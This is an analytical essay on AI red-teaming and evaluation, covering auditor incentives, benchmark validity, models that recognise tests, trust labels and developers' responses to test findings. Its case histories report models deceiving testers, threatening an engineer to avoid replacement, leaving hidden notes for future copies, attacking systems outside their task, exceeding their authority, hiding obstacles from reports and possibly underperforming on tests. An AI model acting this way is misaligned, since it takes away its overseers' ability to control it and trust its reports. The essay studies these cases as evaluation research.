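Feffer and colleagues propose a bank of questions for red teams to answer before, during and after a test. Before starting, the team should say who its members are and why they were chosen, which version of the model it will attack, which safeguards are in place, what threat it has in mind, how much risk is acceptable and what would count as success. Questions about the test itself cover time, computing power, instructions, access and methods. Afterwards, the team should record who will see the report, what the exercise cost, who is responsible for fixing the problems found, how the fixes will be checked and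 what happens if they aren't made.

For example, a team testing an e-mail assistant against scammers' hidden instructions might decide in advance that the assistant passes if no more than one instruction in a thousand gets a malicious link into a summary. If 12 in a thousand succeed, the assistant has failed, and the developer can't easily present the result as reassuring. Without the limit, the developer could announce that the assistant resisted 98.8% of attacks.

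The list is presented as only a starting point, and scoring the answers is left to later research, so a developer could answer every question badly and still claim to have used the list.

### What has changed since

Official expectations have become more formal. President Biden's executive order, which prompted much of the review, is no longer in force, but the European Council adopted the EU's AI Act in May 2024. According to Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, the act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to disclose their adversarial testing.

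Governments also set up a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), it has ten members and has issued a best-practice document on third-party evaluation. The introduction says that shared methods are needed to "build trust and support confident adoption". Supporters of the legitimation objection can cite this as clear evidence that testing is meant to help people accept AI. But building trust is not wrong if the tests justify it, and the network says it wants to strengthen the science behind them.

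The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association of AI developers, describes a process in which in-house teams assess a model's dangerous capabilities and then the measures meant to contain them. Outside assessors can support both stages "where appropriate", which leaves developers much the same freedom that Google had asked NIST for. Evaluators told NPR in 2026 that there were still no standards for what a report must include, although several organisations had voluntarily adopted AEF-1.

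### Accounts from inside the companies

Insiders know about unpublished tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew on tests of more than 100 Microsoft products, which gave them a far wider view than six public cases could give. But Microsoft's red team doesn't design the fixes, so its members may not be the best sources on what happened after the tests. They also work for the company whose products they describe.

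*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) dates the company's use of outside red-teamers to the 2022 launch of DALL-E 2, an image generator. OpenAI told NIST that it retests ChatGPT when it changes the product's interface, even if the underlying model stays the same. Retesting is sensible because a model that was harmless in a chat window may cause harm once it can read someone's e-mail. But this is the company's own account, and the public cannot easily check how often it follows this practice.

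The OpenAI paper adds that NIST's guidelines were to draw partly on methods that developers such as OpenAI had already built into their releases. NIST had good reason to draw on the developers, who had the most experience, but a developer that complies with the resulting guidelines may only be doing what it did before.

### Testing the organisation as well

Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to test the organisation as well as the model. The idea draws partly on safety engineering, where researchers have long studied how ordinary working habits contribute to disasters. Singh and colleagues make a similar case and mention the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In both cases, researchers examined the routines of the people who ran the equipment as well as its faults.

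A red team at an AI developer might report a serious fault through the management chain a week before launch and see whether the report reaches anyone with the power to delay. Prompting the model can't test this. It matters because, as Feffer and colleagues point out, an in-house team has conflicting interests and may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who would recommend it usually have no power to block it.

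This kind of testing requires the company's agreement, and few companies would also publish the result. It could therefore improve safety a good deal without adding much to the public record.

### The public at DEF CON

Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. They describe a common pattern in which organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to a system, invite them to provoke bad behaviour, and use the results to reduce that behaviour and to test future models. In this pattern, the public takes part only after the system is built.

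The organisers of the 2023 exercise at DEF CON billed it as the largest ever. Each of the 2,000 visitors completed a single task. If each took 50 minutes, the top of the range that Feffer and colleagues give for crowdsourced testers, they worked about 1,700 hours in total. That is roughly ten months of work for one full-time tester, but split into sessions too short for a difficult attack.

The event at the hacker conference was meant to do more than save a company ten months' wages. The research institute Data & Society (2023), which studies technology's effects on society, describes it as an experiment in lowering the technical expertise that red-teaming requires. In its policy brief, the institute accepts that red-teaming, done well, can find vulnerabilities and help people address them. But it adds that red-teaming does not fill the gap in regulation, because doing so would take enforceable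 rights or a democratic say over the technology. Two years later, Singh and colleagues credit public events with teaching people how to use these models while staying alert to their failures.

*Experimental Publics*, a paper on the same kind of event, distinguishes roughly between instrumental feedback, which helps a developer repair a product, and deliberative feedback, in which people argue about what they want from the product and whether they want it at all. Instrumental feedback is easier for a company to advertise, because the company can truthfully say that thousands of people took part, even though none of them could change its plans.

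### Four days with GPT-6 Astra

Outside evaluators now sometimes publish the conditions of their work as well as the results. SecureBio did so after testing GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to NPR, SecureBio disclosed that it had reduced the scope of its assessment. It had four of the agreed five business days, compared with AEF-1's suggested minimum of 20.

Someone who read only that an independent organisation had assessed the model's biological risks might assume the assessment was thorough, even though the assessors had cut it down to fit the time available.

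SecureBio helped to write AEF-1, so the figure of 20 days is partly the evaluators' own estimate of what they need, and a developer could reasonably dispute it. The missing fifth day would be harder to dispute, because OpenAI had agreed to it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives much less space to outside testers than to OpenAI's own staff. The UK AISI's tests of whether the model behaves as intended take up about two pages, and Apollo Research's take up one at most. OpenAI's own tests of how well people can monitor the model take up about 27. Page counts are a crude measure because a short summary can represent a lot of work.

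According to SecureBio's other reports, it had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, or six weekdays. It received GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, 15 weekdays in all. The time fell and then rose, but stayed below 20 weekdays.

That longer test also produced the kind of record missing in 2024. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how testers asked the model for help evading the checks that guard against dangerous orders of synthetic DNA. OpenAI's separate biological filters were switched off so that testers could see whether the model would refuse by itself. Earlier pre-release models had refused every time, but this one refused only 2.1% of the requests. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all the requests.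 OpenAI released the model publicly on 17 November.

Feffer and colleagues asked for reports that state, among other things, what resources the testers used, how the results compare with a stated goal and what the developer repaired. SecureBio's report gives the dates, the scores of human experts for comparison, and the refusal rates before and after the repair. Readers still have to trust the evaluator on some points. SecureBio withholds details that could help someone do harm, and lets developers ask it to remove confidential business information. It does not let them remove results for being unfavourable, and it promises to say whether any cut affects its conclusions.

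Even with a record this good, nobody can tell how much harm the repair prevented. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused all these requests throughout, because the separate filters blocked them. The repair matters if someone gets past those filters or has permission to use the model without them. SecureBio gives both as reasons to want a second layer of protection, which seems right. But estimating the benefit would require knowing how often either will happen, what those users would have done with the help, and whether OpenAI's own staff would have caught the weakness before 17 November.

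## Experiments on who pays the tester, what tests detect and whom they reassure

Readers of a red-team report have to trust the testers, who usually depend on the developer for access, money or both. No experiment seems to have tested whether this dependence changes what AI testers report. But economists have run an experiment on factory inspections, which is the best available evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own inspectors.

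### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hires and pays a private firm, which is supposed to visit three times a year to measure pollutants. By 2009, the state's pollution board, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost around 40,000, so some auditors presumably weren't taking all the measurements.

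Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to try out different rules. They took 473 factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions and randomly put 233 of them under a new system for two years, leaving 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so the factory couldn't choose a lenient one.
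- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of a fee from the factory.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were close to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. If factories had been aiming to pass by a narrow margin, the engineers' readings would have clustered there too.

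Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so honest firms joining the new scheme can't explain the improvement. Auditors under the new rules still put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

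About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Accurate reports probably changed behaviour mainly at factories that had reason to fear a severe penalty. The board seldom imposed its harshest penalties on a factory slightly over the limit, but did so more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit.

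Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so nobody can say how much of the effect came from the change in who paid the auditors. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but all the auditors in the new system became eligible at the same time, so this comparison wasn't randomised. The estimated fall in pollution also depends on a few very dirty factories under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were real. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors.

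### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues believe that auditors have poor incentives to tell the truth in every market where the audited party hires them, though they caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. AI evaluators may also try to please a developer to keep their access to its next model, even if the developer pays them nothing. Paying evaluators from a central fund wouldn't remove that motive, but having someone other than the developer choose them might. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in fields where auditors need time to learn a client's business, which would probably suit AI too.

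The kind of misconduct carries over less well. Auditors in Gujarat made up numbers, and there is no comparable evidence about AI evaluators. Pressure on them would more likely affect which tests they agree to leave out, or how gently they word a bad result, and an outsider would struggle to detect either. AI evaluators are also few and well known, so a reputation for accuracy should be worth more to them than to a small audit firm in Surat. (Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets give better incentives, but add that in the United States concentration alone hasn't kept reports reliable.)

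Gujarat also had a legal limit for each pollutant and a board that could cut off a factory's electricity. AI developers face no such agreed limits, and often no authority that must act on a bad report. The trial gives little reason to expect honest reports alone to change how developers behave.

The repeat visits seem the easiest part to adapt to red-teaming. A second team could rerun a random sample of an evaluator's tests on the same version of the model. In one respect this would be easier than checking a chimney, because a saved copy of a model doesn't change between visits. But the comparison is informative only if two competent teams normally get similar answers. Engineers with the same instruments generally do, but it's much less clear that red teams would.

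### Whether two red teams would agree

No published study appears to have given separate red teams the same system and compared what they found. The nearest evidence is *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), which examines organisers' instructions for earlier exercises and then simulates red-teaming with AI attackers. Changing the instructions changed both the attacks and the harms found. The researchers fixed the random seeds and mostly set the models to produce their most likely output, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

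Human testers bring their own ideas and might follow instructions less closely than a model does. They might also disagree for reasons that a simulation doesn't include, such as differences in what they know about chemistry. Either way, a developer that writes the instructions can influence the findings without anyone lying, and the changes in Gujarat would not prevent that.

We could also use agreement between teams to estimate how many faults both had missed. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose two red teams each find 20 faults in a model. If 10 faults are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 10 = 40, of which the teams have together found 30. If only 2 are on both lists, the estimated total is 200, of which they have found 38.

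The method assumes that the teams work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. The second assumption is surely false, and the estimate will be too low because both teams will tend to find the easy faults. Even so, a rough lower estimate of the faults that remain would be more useful to a regulator than an announcement that testers found 20 and the developer fixed them.

Teams often summarise their work as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that get a harmful response. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), by a group of Microsoft employees, questions comparisons between these rates. Such comparisons can mislead when teams count successes differently. If two teams test the same model and each attempt at an attack has a 5% chance of working, a team that tries each attack once will report about 5%. A team that makes ten independent attempts and counts any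 success will report about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). Readers could easily conclude that the second team had tested a far more dangerous model.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

Standard benchmarks avoid some of this trouble because every model answers the same questions, but those questions may not measure safety. *Safetywashing*, by Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and several universities, examined whether models score better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable in general.

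The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as school mathematics and medical questions. They combined each model's scores into one capability score, using the weighting that best captures how the models differ (the "first principal component"). This accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking.

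The measure is Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. It runs from 1, when the rankings are identical, to −1, when they are reversed. The five models in this table are invented, and rank 1 is best.

| Model | General ability | Truthfulness quiz | Resistance to jailbreaks |
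|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 3 |

On the quiz, only D and E are out of order, each by one place, so S is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A developer could climb this ranking by training a bigger model and doing no safety work. For jailbreaks, S is 9 + 0 + 4 + 9 + 4 = 26 and the correlation is −0.3, so being more capable doesn't help a model resist them.

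Scores on TruthfulQA, a well-known truthfulness benchmark, had an 81% correlation with general capability, and scores on ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, had an 82% correlation. Scores on the mathematics sections of the two main American college admissions tests correlate with each other about as strongly. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated with general capability strongly enough to worry the researchers.

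A more truthful model is better, whatever made it more truthful, but a developer shouldn't present the score as evidence of extra care. Ren and colleagues give the example of BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. One part of BBQ supplies the information needed to answer each question, and the benchmark's creators included it only for comparison. That part mostly measures question-answering and has a 77% correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety metric.

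How researchers score a test can matter as much as the questions. A model is well calibrated if it is right 90% of the time when it assigns its answers 90% confidence. A model that always assigns 50% confidence and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always assigns 90% and is right nine times in ten. But the Brier score, a popular measure where lower is better, gives them 0.25 and 0.09, because it also rewards accuracy. Across the chat models, Brier scores on a general-knowledge test had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a purer measure of calibration error had only a 20.1% correlation.

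This study undermines red-teaming less than it undermines benchmarks in general. Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak correlated negatively with capability (−28% to −43%), so those tests were not just measuring capability. But the researchers used attacks that others had prepared in advance, while a good red team adapts its attacks to the model it is testing. They also studied models from 2024 and earlier. And a low correlation doesn't prove that a test measures safety, since a thoroughly bad test would have a low correlation too.

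Some of the relationships between capability and safety scores were strongly negative. More capable models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer, and they contained more knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. An average of several safety scores could therefore rise while the risk of a catastrophe also rose.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a test of the right property can mislead if the model behaves differently during testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared how six models internally represent test prompts and ordinary ones. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell them apart. In all six models, at the layer where the probe worked best, it scored a randomly chosen test prompt higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 70% of the time, compared with the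 50% expected from guessing.

Information inside a model doesn't necessarily affect its behaviour, and a probe might pick up on something superficial, such as the neat formatting of exam questions. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examines both problems in eight experiments on 37 open models. It distinguishes detecting a test from changing safety behaviour because of it, and truly recognising a test from reacting to its format. It concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead people unless researchers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

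Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives harmful answers to 10% of the risky requests it takes for real, but to only 1% of those it takes for tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 2.8% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%). If it also mistakes 20% of real requests for tests, the rate in use will be 8.2%, almost three times what the testers measured. If the model behaved the same way in both cases, the testers would get the right figure no matter how well it recognised tests.

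It is hard to measure whether a model recognises a test, because asking it may reveal that it is being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares the problem to psychology experiments, where people act differently when they know they are being studied. Its probes suggested that models may recognise many of the prompts in existing tests for deception, where a change in behaviour would do the most damage. Good results may still be accurate, but testers now need to show that a model would probably have behaved the same way in ordinary use.

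### Labels and public trust

A misleading test does more harm if people believe it. The experiments closest to the legitimation objection concern certification labels, which tell consumers that somebody has checked an AI system. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed another 302, a sample representative of the Swiss census. The researchers described AI systems for everyday tasks, such as route planning, and for serious ones, such as medical diagnosis or loan approval. Labels increased people's trust in the systems and their willingness to use them, but did less to ease worries about their performance.

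*Beyond Black Boxes* (2026) reports three studies in which a simple label increased people's trust in an AI system and their intention to use it. Listing the principles behind the label increased that intention further. After seeing labelled systems, people also trusted unlabelled ones less. If that holds for red-teaming, a developer that skips outside tests would lose trust once its competitors advertise theirs. This would give developers a commercial reason to arrange tests, though not necessarily good ones. It would also give evaluators some bargaining power, since their refusal would hurt the developer.

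Other researchers have found little or no effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports that seals generally didn't change people's trust in an AI system, but did raise it among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants wanted verification of the system more than any other kind of seal, but understood it least. So a respected evaluator's name could reassure people who don't understand what the evaluator did.

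Wording alone may have little effect. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024) found that calling a car's AI "trustworthy" made no statistically significant difference to whether people thought such systems abuse the information they have about users. This was one of several questions, and the margin of error allows for a modest effect in either direction.

One proposed explanation for the conflicting results is a "trust tipping point". *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a review and interview study, describes this as the theory that labels help most with moderately trustworthy systems and less with those at either extreme. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), which concerns automated investment advice, instead describes labels as raising trust in systems below a certain level of trustworthiness and adding nothing above it. The difference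 matters because critics of red-teaming worry most about the worst systems, and in the robo-advisor version a label could raise trust most in those systems.

People's survey answers may also be poor predictors of what they do. The robo-advisor paper cites survey data in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisors called professional designations very important in choosing a financial adviser. It examines whether formal verification could change how people invest without changing how much they say they trust the system. Most of the label experiments measure only trust and intentions, so they can't rule out a similar gap between what people say and what they do with AI in general.

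### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies tests a claim about red-teaming. A label usually means a system has passed, while a red-team report lists ways it failed. People might find the report reassuring because somebody looked for failures, or alarming because of the failures found. They might also react differently to a name they know, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, than to a seal researchers invented.

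A suitable experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could describe the same system to everyone and randomly vary what they say about testing. One group would read nothing about testing, another would read that outside experts had red-teamed the system, and a third would read a summary of the faults, including any that the developer hadn't fixed. Pfeuffer's *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* already uses a design that allows for unfavourable ratings. Its traffic-light labels for imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants range from low to high trustworthiness, and some participants see no label. A red-teaming experiment should include officials and corporate buyers as well as consumers, because officials' and buyers' decisions have more influence on a release.

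The existing studies all indicate that an announcement of testing leaves out much of what people need to judge the test. Gujarat's auditors reported different readings when the rules changed, AI attackers found different harms when their instructions changed, and models may act differently when they detect a test. The seal experiment suggests that some people rely on the name on the seal instead of these details. Together, these results make it plausible that people trust tests more than they should. No study has compared how much safer a system became with how much safer people believed it was.

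None of these experiments has tested whether reassured people let a developer release a system sooner or accept weaker rules. Developers are unlikely to let researchers randomise their launches, so the evidence on that part of the objection has to come from what developers did when testers gave them a reason to wait.

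## What developers did after testers reported problems

Developers decide when to launch a model, so their decisions after bad results are the best evidence on whether testing ever delays or prevents a launch. What the public knows about the earlier cases comes mostly from testers and employees who talked about them. By 2026 developers were publishing far more about their decisions, though they still chose what to include.

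### GPT-4 and a tester who went to the board

Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur whose company was an early OpenAI customer, spent about two months in 2022 testing GPT-4 before its release. He described the experience a year later on his podcast, *The Cognitive Revolution*. The first version he tried complied with almost any request. When he posed as someone who wanted to slow AI down, its suggestions included assassinating leading figures in the field. OpenAI then gave him a version that was supposed to refuse such requests, but he bypassed its safeguards with simple tricks. He also thought the testing was limited, with a few dozen testers, many of them hardly active, and little guidance.

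Labenz took his worries to a member of OpenAI's board, who had not tried the model. OpenAI then removed Labenz from the programme, apparently because he had discussed the model with outsiders.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about seven months after it finished training the underlying model. The system card printed answers from an early version next to answers from the launch version, showing that the model had learned to refuse many harmful requests. Labenz later credited OpenAI with taking its time. So the faults he reported did get attention, but he lost his access after complaining about the quality of the testing. Because many people tested GPT-4, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which fixes the company would have made without him.

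### Shorter tests in 2024 and 2025

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed important safety tests of its GPT-4o model into a single week. Managers had set a May launch date, and one person told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. It published the model's system card in August, almost three months after people started using the model.

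The employees were complaining about time rather than reporting a fault. They may have completed every planned test and found nothing that justified a delay. But a team that finds a serious problem on the sixth day of a seven-day test has one day to persuade managers to postpone, so a fixed date makes any finding less likely to change the launch.

The complaint came up again in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI employees were worried about the speed of releases and lacked the time to complete tests properly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. The newspaper reported that some testers had only days with new models, while testers of GPT-4 had had months. Tom's Guide adds that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all been accused of neglecting safety, and that safety reports were often missing when models launched. OpenAI responded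 by opening a public web page with its models' scores on tests for harmful content, jailbreaks and factual errors, which made results easier to find but did not lengthen the tests.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, either to the public or inside the company. Apollo had tested the model for strategic deception, which means misleading people to get its way, and found that it did this too often. Among other things, the model tried to write self-spreading malicious software, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo had set up extreme situations, and thought that many of these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

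Anthropic published the advice in the system card when it released Claude Opus 4 that May. It said it had trained the model further and largely dealt with the problems. It also said the early version had been ready to obey harmful instructions partly because the company had left out a training dataset by mistake. The released model still misbehaved in some contrived tests, including one in which it threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced.

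Anthropic never released the version that Apollo objected to, but Apollo's objection may not have stopped a release. Developers don't normally release early versions, so Anthropic would probably have kept training this one anyway. Apollo's advice may have changed what the training focused on, and it certainly changed what the public knew. The evidence that the final model was better came mainly from Anthropic's own tests.

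### GPT-6 Astra: delay and restricted access

The fullest public record concerns GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's internal rules, the Preparedness Framework, set a "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. A model meets it if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

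On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after its latest internal tests, it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had reached that conclusion the night before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's technical staff had said earlier that week that the company was also slowing its testing while it improved its security.

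In later tests, OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and let it work without advice. After 29 hours it had a working attack against a version that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra also broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

The outside company Irregular found large gains as well. Astra solved 86 of its 226 hardest realistic hacking challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. So OpenAI's employees reported the more alarming result, even though they had the stronger interest in a launch. (The two teams used different targets and may have meant different things by "hardened".)

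*Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. The company trained the model to refuse more hacking requests, and on OpenAI's own jailbreak tests Astra refused 91.5% of such requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also added software that monitors the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. It limited the advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers at first, with wider access for defenders to follow. Anthropic had done something similar in June, when it released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for hacking.

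After other OpenAI models breached the company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, so it would be wrong to credit the pause to the tests of Astra. *Path to Astra* gives no original launch date, so the length of the delay is unknown. The model launched on 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first and that paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days.

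### What the outside testers found in Astra

The warnings about hacking ability led to visible changes. It is harder to say what came of the outside testers' findings on whether Astra stays within its instructions.

The UK AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked open-source software unrelated to the exercise. In some of these runs it invented false identities, or made honest contributions to a project to win its developers' trust before adding malicious code. When AISI stated more clearly that the internet was off limits, the attacks fell to 2 in 500 runs. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how far this explained its behaviour.

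OpenAI's own test of a similar fault gave a much better result. OpenAI built the test after the Hugging Face breach, and it covered two planted services. When a tempting target was placed outside the assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. Both results can hold, since a model can leave one kind of target alone and attack another. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's figure would be far more confident than one who saw both.

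Apollo had three days to test a nearly finished version of Astra, and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo warned that low rates like Astra's were not substantial evidence either way, because the testing time was short and Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested.

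OpenAI printed Apollo's warning and AISI's findings in the system card, but its account of AISI's results doesn't mention any fix made in response. Six days after the launch, it revised the card to stress that a test without failures doesn't prove a model reliable in other settings. OpenAI's shorter *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and mentions neither AISI nor Apollo. It does report one unfavourable result, that Astra's reasoning had become a less reliable guide to misbehaviour. OpenAI released the model anyway and extended its monitoring.

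Critics picked up the findings that the overview had left out. Transformer wrote that Astra's awareness of being tested had made Apollo's tests somewhat useless. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* treats the AISI and Apollo results as strong evidence that the model is misaligned. It too is selective. It cites the 0.17% rate of falsified data, which was far lower than the earlier model's, and says that minor warnings from OpenAI's monitoring were almost equally common for both models. But OpenAI's system card reports them on 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a drop of about 30%.

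OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group drew on an internal report about the safeguards to make its recommendation, and the company's leaders then judged the safeguards sufficient. The public got only a summary, which leaves out details useful to attackers, so outsiders can't check whether the group recommended the release with reservations.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a cancelled release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release the model. According to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026), the decision followed internal testing.

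OpenAI held off on releasing GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". It also fell short in how it told users about the work it had done. Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Jain said that a model that stops at every obstacle is useless, but one that pushes on regardless may do things nobody permitted.

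This is the clearest case of a test stopping a release, but the public learned very little about it. An executive described it in a few sentences, without saying how often the model overstepped, what pass mark it missed or whether OpenAI's staff went on using it. OpenAI did put another model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol, on sale.

Other pressures could also explain the decision. OpenAI's agents had recently entered government websites without permission, and on the day of the announcement the company apologised for how it had handled one such incident in Australia. Another scandal about a model exceeding its authority would have hurt the company. The fault was also a commercial problem, because customers dislike software that takes unauthorised actions and then describes them badly. The same test results might not have stopped the release a year earlier.

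On the same day, AISI published a study in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unprompted simulated attacks considerably more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. OpenAI had held back one model, 6.1, for exceeding its authority while already selling another, Astra, that had shown a version of the same fault in an outside test. 6.1 may have been worse, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell without figures for both models on the same test.

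### GPT-6.2 Astra: what OpenAI disclosed seven weeks later

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it cancelled 6.1. In the meantime, it paused training of its most capable systems. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that training resumed only after the company cut off the models' internet access. The release came days before Anthropic was due to list its shares, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

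OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on the same day. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes its main findings. The new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting on their work. That sounds close to one of the two faults that had kept 6.1 off the market. OpenAI may have judged the fault milder this time, or decided that the model's other behaviour made up for it. The card does discuss the subject openly, in a section headed "Blocker Deception".

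OpenAI did respond to some of the other results. Because the new models had become easier to jailbreak, it made them refuse more high-risk requests. It also planned to limit the version with fewer restrictions on hacking to a smaller group of approved users. The repair that followed SecureBio's finding about DNA orders remains the best-documented case of a developer fixing a fault before release after an outside evaluator reported it.

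OpenAI's own tests of 6.2's biological knowledge suggested little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while the firm Sequitur Research found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model detected that it was being tested and held back. This is one reader's guess, and differences between the tests could also explain the gap. If the guess is right, a developer could respond conscientiously to every finding and still release a model whose most dangerous abilities nobody had measured.

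### The outcomes compared

A single release can belong under several headings, because a developer may fix one fault and leave another. The table therefore lists findings and complaints instead of models.

| Model | Who raised the problem | Problem | Developer's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Labenz and other outside testers | Early versions helped with harmful requests | Trained the model to refuse more | Changed |
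| GPT-4o (2024) | OpenAI employees | Too little time for tests | Kept the launch date | Unknown |
| OpenAI's models of early 2025 | OpenAI employees | Too little time for tests | Later published more scores | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Apollo | Early version often deceived | Trained it further before release | Changed |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | OpenAI's staff | Critical hacking ability | Postponed release, added safeguards, restricted access | Delayed and changed |
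| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | UK AISI | Simulated attacks outside the task | Published the finding, described no repair | Unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | OpenAI's staff | Exceeded its authority, reported poorly to users | Cancelled the release | Stopped |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | SecureBio | Helped evade checks on DNA orders | Updated the model before release | Changed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | OpenAI's staff | Left known obstacles out of its reports | Disclosed the problem | Apparently released unchanged |

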